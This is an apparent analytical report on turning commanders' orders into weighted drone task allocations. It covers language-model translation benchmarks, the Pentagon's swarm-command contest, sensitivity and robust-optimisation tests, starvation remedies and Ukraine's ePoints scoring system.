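In search and rescue, the closest of these to a drone mission, Lang2LTL got the structure right every time but linked the wrong object in about two formulas out of five. A system that relied on prompting GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, scored 41.8% on structure and 35.4% with grounding.

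*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) used requirements with more deeply nested timing. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid formulas 67.4% of the time, but only 8.3% had the right meaning. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised validity to 78.2% and correct meaning to 14.7%. The most common fault was a name that didn't match anything in the supplied context. Lang2LTL scored 2.1% on this test, despite perfect scores for structure on simpler tests. A staff should therefore test a translator on its own orders before relying on a published score.

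*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes large language models as now the most common way to translate natural language into temporal logic, and reports that they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks. Some translators use models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough to run without a network connection, which would suit a drone team under jamming.

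Even a perfect translation into ordinary temporal logic leaves out how much each target is worth relative to the others, because a plan either satisfies a formula or violates it. For example, a formula can require that the radar site come before the crossings, but it can't express how many villages are worth one crossing.

**Agreement with human choices.** None of these scores measures whether a commander would choose the plan that the draft selects. A reference formulation is one expert's reading of a text. The expert has little to interpret when a textbook problem states every cost, but two experts could turn "the radar comes first" into different references. A draft could then match one of them exactly and still misstate what the commander wants.

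### The Pentagon's contest for swarm commands

The largest current test of such software on military orders has no published scores yet. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the U.S. military, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It offers up to $100 million for software that turns voice, text or touch commands into actions by mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles. Companies work in sprints, and any company that fails a sprint is eliminated.

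Most of what is known about the participants comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and unnamed people. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) contains Bloomberg's account of the bid by Applied Intuition and its partners. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* and UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reprint later Bloomberg stories.

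| Company | Reported role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Intuition | Swarm interface and some digital commands | Selected, as leader of a team |
| Sierra Nevada Corporation | Integration | In Applied Intuition's team |
| Noda AI | Orchestration software that controls the drones | In Applied Intuition's team |
| OpenAI | Translating voice commands into digital instructions | Partner in two selected bids |
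| SpaceX and xAI | Joint proposal, role unreported | Selected |
| Palantir | Unreported | Selected |
| Google | Unreported | Selected, then withdrew on 11 February |
| Anthropic | Translating a commander's intent and coordinating the fleet | Applied but not selected |

OpenAI describes its part as cursory, and a spokesperson said that the company made no bid of its own but that two partners had included its open-source model in theirs. Google's official reason for leaving the contest was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that records refer to an internal ethics review.

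The organisers planned about six months of stages, but the contest was still under way in November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department promised on 19 November to share the results when the contest ends. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators used live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. Software could meet both criteria and still turn priorities into the wrong weights, since an operator who never sees the weights has less work to do.

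### Where translation becomes a decision

The Los Angeles Times reports that some defence officials want to limit language models to translation and not let them control the drones. The Pentagon's sample command for uncrewed boats, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", suits that limit well because it leaves little to interpret and an operator can quickly see whether the boats went the right way.

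Translation is harder to separate from planning in the river order. A language model that assigns each village a weight of 2 has only translated, in the sense that it chose no plan and flew no drone, but the solver drops the radar site because of that weight. For orders about priorities, a rule that limits the model to translation must therefore also bar it from supplying weights on its own. Each number in the draft should come from the order, the staff's data or an answer from the commander, and the draft should identify its source.

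One reason to use a language model is speed. An order can change several times in a morning, and the model can redraft the optimisation problem each time while the engineer works on something else. Officers who have never written such a problem could also describe a mission themselves. Both benefits shrink if the commander has to spend the time saved checking numbers.

A more durable benefit is that the model can identify what the order leaves out. Before writing any code, it can return questions such as "Does 'first' mean earliest or most important?" and "Would you give up the radar site to check all three villages?" A "no" to the second question would keep the site in the two-drone plan. The staff have to ask these questions before launch because the contest guidance says to expect jamming and broken connections, so a drone may be unable to send questions later.

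The case against these tools is that they can supply an answer when they should have prompted the commander for one. A score of 2 looks the same on the screen whether the commander chose it or the model guessed it, and fluent prose around a guess may make it look considered. The wording of an order can also affect the draft in ways the commander didn't intend. For example, the model might turn "first" into a time constraint and "most important" into a weight. The contest guidance requires displays that prevent "false assumptions of control", meaning mistaken beliefs about communications and about what the vehicles will do by themselves. A commander who thinks an invented weight was approved is making a similar mistake.

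### Testing a draft

To check whether the draft depends on the order's wording, the staff write the order in several ways that the commander agrees are equivalent, such as "The radar comes first" and "The radar matters most". They generate several drafts from each version, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. They then compare the plans that the drafts produce on test missions, since two formulas can look different and produce the same plans. The test missions should have too few drones to do every task, so that the weights affect which tasks get done.

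If paraphrasing the order changes the plan, either the order was ambiguous or the model was unreliable. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence, because the model could write 2 for each village every time and still be wrong.

Staff can test the draft by changing one fact whose effect they can predict. If a drone fails, the number of vehicles should change but the weights should stay the same. If the airspace over a village closes, the draft should gain a constraint and the village should keep its score. Renaming a village should not change the plan.

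ReLoop automates a version of this test by changing the numbers in a constraint and checking whether the total responds.

**Example – A shorter flight exposes a missing limit**

With two drones and scores of 5, 3 and 2, the correct total is 12. If the engineer cuts the flying time from 60 minutes to 30, each drone can watch only one crossing, so the total should fall to 6. A draft without the flying-time limit still gives 17.

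This test works only if the engineer tightens the limit. With three drones, raising the flying time from 60 minutes to 90 leaves the total at 17 even in a correct draft, because the team was already completing every task. The test also can't detect a bad weight, because a draft with the wrong score for villages responds to a shorter flying time just as a correct one does.

Weights need to be checked by comparing concrete plans, as an earlier section described for swing weighting. The four efficient plans for two drones make six pairs. Suppose the commander's choices between them match the scores of 100, 30 and 10. A draft with scores of 5, 3 and 2 agrees with the commander on only one pair, rates the two plans equally in another and prefers the wrong plan in the other four.

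A draft with scores of 5, 3 and 1 does much better. It picks the commander's favourite plan, agrees with the commander on four pairs and ties on one. On the remaining pair, the commander prefers the site and the villages to the crossings and the villages, but the draft ranks them the other way round. This error changes nothing with two drones, but if one fails, the software will send the other to the crossings.

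## Testing whether the allocation survives a change of weights

A wrong weight does harm only when it changes what the drones do. In the two-drone river scenario with scores of 5, 3 and 2, raising each crossing from 3 to 4 changes nothing, while lowering each village from 2 to 1 puts the radar site back in the plan. An engineer can find out which weights matter in four steps:

1. Choose a mission with too few drones for all the tasks, because any positive weights pass the test when there is time for everything.
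2. Change one weight at a time and note where the plan changes.
3. Change all the weights together at random, and count how often each plan wins and each task gets done.
4. Ask the commander about any weight that changes the plan within its plausible range.

### One weight at a time

The table shows the second step for the staff's scores. Both crossings change together, and so do the three villages.

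| Score | Staff's value | The no-radar plan stays best | Plan beyond that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar site | 5 | Below 6 | The site, with either the crossings or the villages |
| Each crossing | 3 | Above 2.5 | The site and the villages |
| Each village | 2 | Above 1.67 | The site and the crossings |

A 20% error in any one of these scores is enough to reach or pass the point where the allocation changes. The swing-weighting scores of 100, 30 and 10 can be off by much more. With them, the no-villages plan remains the choice until the site's score falls below 30, each crossing's score falls below 15 or each village's score rises above 20.

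Each range holds only while the other scores stay fixed. If the site's score rises to 5.5 and each village's score falls to 1.8, both are still inside their ranges, but the no-villages plan beats the no-radar plan 11.5 to 11.4.

### Why the plan stays fixed and then jumps

With crossings scored at 3 and villages at 2, the plan that skips the radar site totals 12, and the best plans that include it total r + 6, where r is the site's score. As r rises, the best total increases without jumping, but the best plan changes abruptly at r = 6 because a drone can't examine only part of the site.

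In a problem that allows fractions of tasks, software can report a shadow price, which is how much the best total rises when a limit is loosened by one unit. For the two drones, one more minute of flying time would be enough to examine another sixtieth of the radar site, so its shadow price is 5/60, or 0.083 points. If tasks must be completed whole, giving one drone up to 19 extra minutes adds nothing. The 20th minute adds a full point, because that drone can then examine the site and check a village while the other watches both crossings. An engineer who relied on the shadow price would wrongly expect a battery that lasted ten minutes longer to raise the total.

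### Ties

Once the site's score passes 6, the crossings and the villages tie for the second drone, as the first section noted. The solver then breaks the tie by a rule that may depend on the order of the tasks in a file. The plan therefore has no margin in the other scores, since raising each crossing to 3.01 sends the drone to the crossings and raising each village to 2.01 sends it to the villages. A test that varies only the site's score from 7 to 10 could miss this, because it could return the same plan every time and make the plan look stable.

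To find a tie, the engineer can add a constraint that forbids the plan just found and run the solver again. If the new plan has the same total, the commander should choose between the two. The order ranks crossings above villages, so a second stage that prefers crossings among tied plans would respect that ranking.

### All the weights together

Suppose the staff think the site could be worth anything from 4 to 10, each crossing 2.5 to 3.5 and each village 1.5 to 2.5, with every value in each range equally likely. These ranges keep the commander's ranking. The table shows the results of a very long run of random draws.

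| Plan | Share of draws in which it is best | Average scores in those draws (site, crossing, village) |
|---|---|---|
| No villages | 39% | 7.6, 3.1, 1.8 |
| No crossings | 35% | 7.9, 2.9, 2.2 |
| No radar | 26% | 4.9, 3.1, 2.1 |
| Mixed | 0% | None |

The team examines the site in 74% of the weight draws, watches the crossings in 65% and checks the villages in 61%. The weights don't vary by chance from one real mission to the next, so the drones would visit the site either every time or never. The 74% also depends on the ranges from which the weights are drawn. If the upper limit for the site's weight were 7 instead of 10, the figure would fall to 48%.

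Stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (SMAA) uses such draws to find which weights would justify each plan. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) describes the method for groups who haven't stated their preferences. Its acceptability index corresponds to the second column, and its central weight vector to the third. A confidence factor measures how reliable the choice is when the facts about each plan are uncertain too. A commander may find the third column most useful, because it shows that the no-radar plan suits someone who values the site at about 5.

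A later version, *SMAA-2*, covers every rank as well as the first, so it can reveal a compromise that often ranks second. It would not favor the mixed plan, which cannot rank first under any positive weights and ranks second in only about 4% of these draws.

If the staff know only part of the commander's preferences, they can keep only the draws that agree with what they know. Van Valkenhoef's software for the statistics language R does this for statements such as "the site is worth more than two crossings".

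### The largest regret

Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best possible score under the same weights. Suppose only the radar site's score is uncertain and lies between 4 and 10.

| Plan | Regret if the site is worth 4 | Regret if it is worth 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radar | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| No villages or no crossings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Minimising the largest regret keeps the radar site. With crossings weighted at 3 and villages at 2, this rule includes the site whenever the midpoint of its weight range is above 6. A range of 4 to 7 would exclude it, because the midpoint is 5.5. The staff should therefore set both ends of the range carefully.

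Maximising the worst possible score would drop the site, because the no-radar plan always scores 12, while no plan with the site scores more than 10 if the site is worth only 4. That rule makes little sense here, because it is meant to guard against bad outcomes, and a value of 4 would only mean that the commander cares less about the site.

A weakness of regret is that it depends on which scores the engineer holds fixed. In the table, a point is always worth half a village. If the engineer instead fixes the site at 1 and rescales the other scores, the largest regret is 0.4 without the site and 0.5 with it, so the rule now drops the site even though the commander's possible preferences haven't changed. The rule is therefore safest when the staff already agree on what a crossing and a village are worth.

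### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation is a way to find a plan that still does well when the numbers are worse than expected. The simplest version gives each number an interval and assumes that they all take their worst values at once, which is often too pessimistic. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) presents a method that lets the planner adjust how cautious to be. The "price" is how much the plan's score under the expected values drops in return for protection.

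In the version for yes-or-no choices, at most Γ values go wrong at once. Let yⱼ be 1 if a drone does task j, and let dⱼ be the most that its score sⱼ could fall. The software has to

maximise Σⱼ sⱼ yⱼ − (the sum of the Γ largest dⱼ among the tasks in the plan).

**Example – Smoke over the river**

The site is now worth 7 points, each crossing 3 and each village 2. Smoke could spoil part of the pictures, reducing the score by up to 3 points at the site and up to 1 at any other target.

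| Targets under smoke (Γ) | Site and crossings | Site and villages | Crossings and villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The plan that protects against smoke over one target leaves out the radar site. If there is no smoke, this cautious plan scores 12 instead of 13. Protecting against smoke over five targets brings the site back, because the plan with the site and crossings can lose only three tasks.

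The same Γ is a stricter test for a short plan. At Γ = 3, smoke covers every target in the first plan but leaves two clear in the last. In *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, Poss (2013) lets Γ depend on the plan chosen, which is less conservative than a fixed Γ, especially for plans with few items.

The method also stays practical for larger teams. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025), which applies it to street routes, explains that the method requires solving the ordinary problem at most n + 1 times for n uncertain costs.

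The smoke problem, with six uncertain scores, would therefore take at most seven ordinary runs. Other ways of describing joint errors can make the problem much harder to solve. *A Parametrized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) notes that ellipsoidal sets, which bound the errors within a rounded shape, typically make such yes-or-no problems intractable.

### Ranges for each pairing of robot and task

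A task's score can also differ between drones, for example because one is further away. In *Assessing Optimal Assignment under Uncertainty*, Liu and Shell calculate how much the score of each robot-task pairing can change before the best assignment changes. Their method covers teams in which each robot does one task.

| | Radar site | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Drone 2 | 7 | 5 |

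Sending drone 1 to the site and drone 2 to the crossing scores 14, and the reverse scores 13, so the plan uses the first assignment. The score for a pairing in the plan can fall by the difference between the best total and the best total without that pairing before the plan changes. Drone 1's score for the site can therefore fall by 1, from 9 to 8. Drone 2's score for the site, which is not in the plan, can likewise rise by 1, from 7 to 8. These ranges apply only when one score changes at a time. If drone 1's score for the site falls to 8.4 and drone 2's rises to 7.6, the assignment changes even though both scores are within their ranges.

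When each robot takes one task, allowing fractional assignments doesn't raise the best total, so shadow prices give a usable range for each weight. That range can be too narrow. In Liu and Shell's three-robot example, it lets the weight of one unused pairing rise to 11, but the true limit is 12. The range also applies only when a single weight changes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Bottleneck Assignment Problems* (2021) cites several earlier methods with the same limitation.

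Liu and Shell turn the ranges into a rule for when to commit to an assignment. Each robot calculates the probability that its scores will stay within adjusted ranges. If any probability is below a threshold, the robot improves its estimate before the team accepts the assignment. They tested the rule with a threshold of 70% and three robots travelling to three places, where some of the robots had uncertain position estimates. A trial succeeded if the robots completed the best assignment for their true positions.

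| Robots unsure of their position | Simulation, without the rule | Simulation, with the rule | Physical robots, without | Physical robots, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Two | 30% | 75% | 35% | 75% |
| Three | 15% | 65% | 20% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the smallest difference, 14 successes against 10, could be due to chance. The other differences are larger. The robots that stopped to find their position also finished slightly sooner on average, because they changed assignments less often on the way.

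### Robust planning for drones

In *A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem*, Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How (2006) warn that robust plans can be overly conservative on long missions, and that frequent replanning causes churning, in which drones keep switching tasks as new measurements arrive. They combine robust plans with a filter against churning. In their simulations, the combination improved the worst results and limited the switching. Alighanbari's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs*, explains that the filter penalises changes to the plan and adjusts the penalties according to earlier changes. It reports that the combination performed better than either part alone.

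In the river scenario, the drones would change plans most often when the site's estimated score hovers around 6. With a penalty of 0.5 for changing the plan, they would add the site only above 6.5 and drop it only below 5.5. The penalty reduces switching, but it also makes the result depend on which plan came first.

A safety margin can protect against delays instead. Er, Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2025), in *RSPECT*, plan for drones that recharge on ground vehicles, and require that

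planned flight time + margin ≤ the longest possible flight.

They prove that no drone runs out of energy if delays in the air and on the ground stay within their margins. Larger margins rule out more plans and may lengthen the mission. In simulations with one drone, one vehicle and five points to visit, their method took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for branch and cut, but its missions were about 10% longer. These maps had no obstacles, so the comparison doesn't test how well the margins keep drones from running out of energy.

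**Example – A one-minute margin removes the first priority**

The engineer reserves one of each drone's 60 minutes for wind. The radar site, both crossings together, and all three villages together would each take one drone the full 60 minutes, so no drone can do any of these three jobs. The best plan is now for each drone to watch one crossing and check one village. This plan scores 10 instead of 12, and no score for the radar site would put that site back in the plan.

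A team can also hedge by sending more robots than a task may need. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* tests an alternative called AURA, which gives robots useful work near tasks that may need their help. In its simulated relief missions, search tasks were worth 400 and might turn out to need a debris-clearing robot, while ordinary clearing tasks were worth 100. The paper compares the methods over 40 random layouts with six robots, three search tasks and seven clearing tasks. The table covers the case where search robots had less time to solve the problem themselves.

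| Method | Value lost | Search tasks missed | Clearing tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CBBA | 20.95% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Redundant robots | 7.26% | 0.00 | 1.38 |
| AURA | 6.58% | 0.00 | 1.25 |

Robust CBBA, from Ponda's *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (2012), averages over random samples but doesn't position robots to help. Sending redundant robots protected every search task but missed about twice as many clearing tasks. With more time for recovery, AURA's loss fell to 5.31%, compared with 7.42% for redundancy. On these averages, AURA loses less than Robust CBBA as long as a search task is worth more than about 0.7 clearing tasks, so the ranking of the three methods depends little on the weights. However, the methods might plan differently with other weights.

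### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

The site's score could be uncertain because the staff don't know whether the radar is working, or because they don't know how much the commander wants to see it. More reconnaissance could settle the question of fact but not the question of value.

When a task's value depends on an unknown fact, it often makes sense to average over the possibilities. Suppose the radar site is worth 10 if the radar is working and 4 if it isn't, with equal chances. Its average value is 7, so the plan that includes the site averages 13, while the plan without it scores 12. Over many missions with different radars, the good and bad results balance out. On a single mission, a cautious commander may still want to limit the worst result.

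Now suppose the radar is certainly working, but the engineer doesn't know whether the commander values the site at 4 or 10. Averaging gives the same 7 and the same plan. But if the true value is 4, the plan falls 2 points short on every mission, and no other mission makes up the loss. According to a review of robust optimisation (Bertsimas, 2011), the worst-case approach may be the only reasonable one when uncertainty isn't random or nobody knows the probabilities. This applies to a preference the commander hasn't stated, although the commander can usually state it.

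One question is enough here: "Would you leave all three villages unchecked to have the radar site examined?" A "yes" means the site's weight is above 6, and a "no" means it is below. If 4 and 10 are equally likely, an engineer who asks can expect a score of 14 (16 half the time and 12 the other half), while one who plans for the average weight can expect 13. The answer is therefore worth 1 point, or half a village, and before launch getting it takes only the time to ask.

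Asking the commander is better than choosing a cautious plan when the answer could change the plan, the commander can be reached and the answer is worth the delay. If every plausible answer leads to the same plan, the staff don't need to ask. If jamming has cut off the commander, minimising the largest regret is a reasonable fallback, provided the staff agreed on the range of scores before the drones took off.

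## Finding and repairing allocations that are optimal but unintended

A plan can stay the same under every change of weights and still look wrong to the commander. The cause may be wrong travel times in the software, a goal or limit missing from the formula, or a better plan that the solver missed. Adjusting the weights until the plan looks right can leave the fault in place for the next mission.

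### Scoring the plan the commander expected

The engineer can start by asking the commander which plan seemed obvious, entering it by hand and scoring it with the same objective function. The result narrows down the cause:

- If the expected plan breaks a constraint, either the plan is impossible or the constraint or its data are wrong.
- If it scores higher than the software's plan, the solver missed it.
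- If it scores the same or lower, the engineer compares the two totals term by term to see where the difference comes from.

In the two-drone mission with the original scores of 5, 3 and 2, a commander might expect the drones to cover the radar site and both crossings. That plan scores 11, while the optimiser's plan scores 12. The expected plan gains 5 for the site but loses 6 for the villages, so the weights of those tasks determine which plan scores higher. An auction might instead send a drone to the site, for a total of 11, when the commander expected the five smaller tasks. The expected plan then scores higher, at 12, so the remedy is a better solver.

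Few commanders could write out a whole plan for thirty tasks. The engineer can instead take the one feature the commander found missing, such as "a drone examines the site", add it as a constraint and solve again. The drop in the total score is how much the plan loses under the current formula by including that feature. If the total rises, the first search did not find the highest-scoring plan.

Different symptoms call for different follow-up tests.

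| Symptom | Possible causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The top task is missing | Its weight is too low, or the data show no drone able to do it | Multiply its score by 1,000. If it is still missing, look at the data, the constraints and the solver |
| A drone stays idle | The objective is total travel, the goals are already met, or the attrition price is too high | Make the drone do its nearest task and see which term gets worse |
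| No drone ever does a certain task | Other tasks always score higher, or a constraint rules it out | Remove all the other tasks. If a drone now does it, the others were displacing it |
| Drones crowd onto easy targets | The formula credits the same result twice, or the time estimates are too low | Score every repeat visit as 0 and see whether the drones spread out |

If none of these tests finds a fault, the formula may omit something the commander cares about. For example, a commander who dislikes sending both drones over the same defended ridge may want a penalty for shared danger or a constraint that forbids it.

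**Example – Two errors that cancel out**

The staff enter 25 minutes for each village instead of 20, so one drone can check only two villages. The radar site scores 5, each crossing 3 and each village 2. The plan that covers the radar site and both crossings now scores 11 and the best plan without the site scores 10, so the software picks the first, which is the one the commander wants.

A month later, someone corrects the time to 20 minutes, and the software drops the site. The weights were wrong from the start, though the correction looks like the cause.

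After any repair, the engineer should therefore rerun old missions and check every plan that changes, including those that nobody had complained about.

### When the distances are wrong

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of how far a fixed-wing drone must fly, because the drone can't turn on the spot. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* compares straight-line distances with Dubins paths, routes of arcs and straight lines that such a drone can fly. Its simulated drones had a minimum turning radius of 80 metres.

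**Example – The nearer target takes longer to reach**

A drone with that turning radius is flying east, with one target 300 metres behind it and another 400 metres ahead. The target behind is closer in a straight line, but to reach it the drone has to fly about 293 metres of arc to turn around and then 300 metres straight. That makes 593 metres in total, so the target ahead is closer in practice.

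In the paper's test, four drones shared 20 tasks in a square 2.5 km across. Switching from straight lines to flyable paths changed the tasks of three of the four drones. The two plans first differed after drone 1 finished task 10. Task 19 was nearer in a straight line but needed a longer turn than task 17, so the drone went to task 17, which changed the tasks left for the others. The objective was total distance, with no task weights, so a weighting error could not have caused the difference.

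In 50 simulations with 25 tasks each, the correct distances alone didn't reduce the total length of the paths the drones would actually fly.

| Planning method | Distance used for planning | Average total flown |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Straight line | 27,070 m |
| Greedy | Flyable path | 27,283 m |
| Greedy, after grouping nearby tasks | Flyable path | 23,268 m |
| Simulated annealing | Straight line | 21,236 m |

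The greedy method did slightly worse with the better distances, because it still chose one task at a time without accounting for where that would leave the drone. Grouping the tasks first cut the total by 15%. Simulated annealing, a slow search that tries many changes to a plan, did best even though it used straight-line distances. The paper treats the simulated annealing result as optimal, but this method is also approximate, so shorter plans may exist. In this test, the choice of solver mattered more than the measure of distance.

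An engineer can check a cost model by comparing planned flight times with logs from past missions. If every planned time is 10% too low, the shortest plan stays the shortest, though the drones may run out of battery. Errors that affect some routes more than others, such as leaving out turns or headwinds, can change which drone the planner assigns to each task.

### Tasks that never get done

Plans that are each reasonable can still add up to a bad result. Suppose the river tasks recur every hour, with scores of 12 for the radar site, 4 for each crossing and 1 for each village. Two drones examine the site and watch the crossings every hour but never reach the villages. This is starvation, the repeated neglect of a task because other tasks always score higher.

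A common-sense remedy is to add 1 to a task's score for each hour it is missed and reset the score when a drone completes the task. The table shows each group's value under this rule.

| Hour | Radar site | Both crossings | Three villages | Two drones do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 3 | Site and crossings |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 | Site and crossings |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 9 | Site and villages |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 3 | Site and crossings |

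The villages get a visit every third hour. With only one drone, however, the same rule works against the commander's ranking. By the third hour, the crossings are worth 12, the same as the site. In the fourth hour they are worth 14, and the drone visits them instead of the site. In the fifth hour the villages are worth 15 and the site 13, so the drone skips the site, the commander's first priority, for a second hour in a row.

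This happens because the bonus applies to each task separately. Every missed hour adds 3 points to the villages as a group and 2 to the crossings, but only 1 to the site.

A cap on the growth can prevent this. If each crossing's score is capped at 5 and each village's at 3, the crossings can total at most 10 and the villages 9. Both are below the site's 12, so a single drone always goes to the site. Two drones still visit the villages every third hour. Like any weights that imitate a ranking, the caps depend on the task list. A fourth village would raise the villages' maximum total to 12, equal to the site's score.

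There are three other remedies. A minimum service level is a constraint, such as "check every village at least once every three hours". A reserved vehicle does only the neglected tasks. Rotation gives the second drone a fixed timetable, which here alternates between crossings and villages. The table compares them over six hours. Totals use the original scores, and any tie goes to the site.

| Remedy | Hours with crossings watched | Hours with villages checked | Total score | Hours at the site if only one drone is left |
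|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 120 | 6 |
| Score growth | 4 | 2 | 110 | 4 |
| Score growth with caps | 4 | 2 | 110 | 6 |
| Minimum service level | 4 | 2 | 110 | 4 |
| One drone reserved for villages | 0 | 6 | 90 | 0 if the reserved drone survives, otherwise 6 |
| Rotation | 3 | 3 | 105 | 6 |

Reserving a drone for the villages only means that the crossings are neglected instead. It makes more sense with three drones, when the reserved one takes nothing from the other tasks. Rotation is easy to explain and lets the villagers know when to expect a drone, but anyone who wants to avoid the drones can also predict when they will come.

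A minimum service level is the best choice if the commander has promised the villages a visit, because the staff can check whether the team kept the promise. They also need to ask whether the promise still holds after a loss, since keeping it would take the last drone away from the site for two of its six hours. If the commander only wants the villages seen when possible, capped growth is safer. In either case, the software should count a task as done only when a drone completes it. If it counts assignments instead, a village that three drones in turn fail to reach will look well served.

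### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine has run a large programme, the Army of Drones Bonus system (also called ePoints), that turns military priorities into numbers, though it steers people rather than an allocation algorithm. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) dates its start as a pilot to August 2024. Units submit video of what they have achieved, officials verify it, and the units spend the points they earn on equipment. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

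The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* says that more than 400 units have joined the updated programme, which also gives points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation. Soldiers receive no personal prize money, according to Mölling in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick*. But Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that National Guard units had accumulated over 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, or about $115 per point.

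The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reported that killing a soldier earned 6 points, up from 2, while destroying a tank earned 40 and damaging one earned 20. At 40 points, destroying a tank had been worth as much as killing 20 soldiers, but was now worth fewer than 7. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as much as killing one. The Washington Post says officials doubled the points for infantry in autumn 2025, and The Independent gives the new value as 12.

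The published figures don't all agree. Shevko gives a starting value of 3 for a soldier and by June 2025 was reporting a rise to 12. DroneXL (2025) lists a tank at 8 points and a drone pilot at 25. The Washington Post reports that the values are now classified and that a pilot counts for twice as much as an infantryman.

Shevko says one reason for the changes was that the old values had unintentionally led some drone teams to chase armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close, so commanders raised the value of infantry. The BBC adds that Russia was also making more use of small groups on foot. A value that was right when it was set can therefore become wrong because the battlefield changed.

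The Independent reports that units in the system killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as the previous October, after the reward for infantry doubled. Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, said the increase "paid off", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026).

Other things changed too. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* cites officials who said 400 units took part in September, up from 95 in August. The Washington Post also attributes Russian losses to massed infantry attacks and to the lack of cover in autumn and winter. None of these figures compares units under the new values with similar units under the old ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase came from the points.

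A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and sometimes attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Crediting each result only once would remove the incentive to attack disabled vehicles, as it does for repeated detections in training. Shevko quotes a drone regiment member who said that missions 10 to 15 km behind the front earned nothing because no second drone could film the result. A colonel Shevko interviewed blamed selfish commanders rather than the points, and said most units cooperated.

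The points also tend to favour units that are already strong. Mölling explains that units have more chances to score where Russia attacks more often, but units in quiet sectors also need to replace lost drones. The effect is limited because units still receive their regular supply, and Shevko reports that many get only 20% of their drones from the bonus. In June 2026, the ministry announced a trial of guaranteed monthly deliveries, with a reserve for extra needs. In allocation terms, the guarantee is a minimum service level and the reserve is reserved capacity.

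**A dispute about the cause.** In early 2026, Ukrainian officers and a former company commander, Ryan O'Leary, argued about why drones were attacking infantry at the front and neglecting supply routes 10 to 40 km behind it. Gusiev, in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, sets out three explanations, which correspond to different faults in an allocation:

- O'Leary blamed the points for infantry, which would be a wrong weight.
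- Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer, said jamming stopped most attack drones from reaching the rear. In an allocator, this would be a limit on which tasks are possible.
- Robert Brovdi, who commands the drone forces, said the corps commanders kept asking for attacks on infantry and that his force was too small. In that case, the crews were doing what their commanders wanted.

Infantry made up 39% of targets in Brovdi's figures, against a planned 30%. All three explanations are consistent with that gap. If jamming is the main cause, raising the points for distant targets will change little until crews have drones that can reach them.

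The ministry has since tried both kinds of remedy. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports a plan to make points depend on range. According to UNITED24 Media, the ministry and the General Staff also allocated 5 billion hryvnias for longer-range strike systems, starting with the units that had done best against distant targets. If distant strikes increase, it will be hard to tell which measure caused the increase.

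The scheme is reasonable evidence that people notice published values and find loopholes in them, and that designers have to keep revising them. It is little evidence of how much an allocator's plan would change with the values, because a crew may ignore the points when an order or a nearby threat matters more, while a solver always follows its formula.

### When the commander's expectation is wrong

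An unexpected plan may also be better than the one the commander had in mind. In the fixed-wing simulations, the shortest plans gave some drones up to eight more tasks than others. The objective was total distance, and the method that divided the flying most evenly produced total distances 20% longer. A commander who had asked for the least flying might mistake the uneven workload for a fault and make the plan worse by changing it.

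The engineer can find out whether the formula or the expectation is wrong by asking the commander to choose between the two plans, as when checking swing weights, without saying which one the software produced. If the commander picks the software's plan, the expectation was wrong and the weights can stay as they are.

If the commander still prefers the expected plan, the engineer asks for the reason and tests it on a mission where that reason doesn't apply. Suppose the commander wants the radar site examined because it could detect the crossing force. The engineer describes the same two-drone mission on a day when no force will cross. If the commander now accepts the plan without the site, the stated reason was the real one, and the site's score should rise whenever a crossing is planned.

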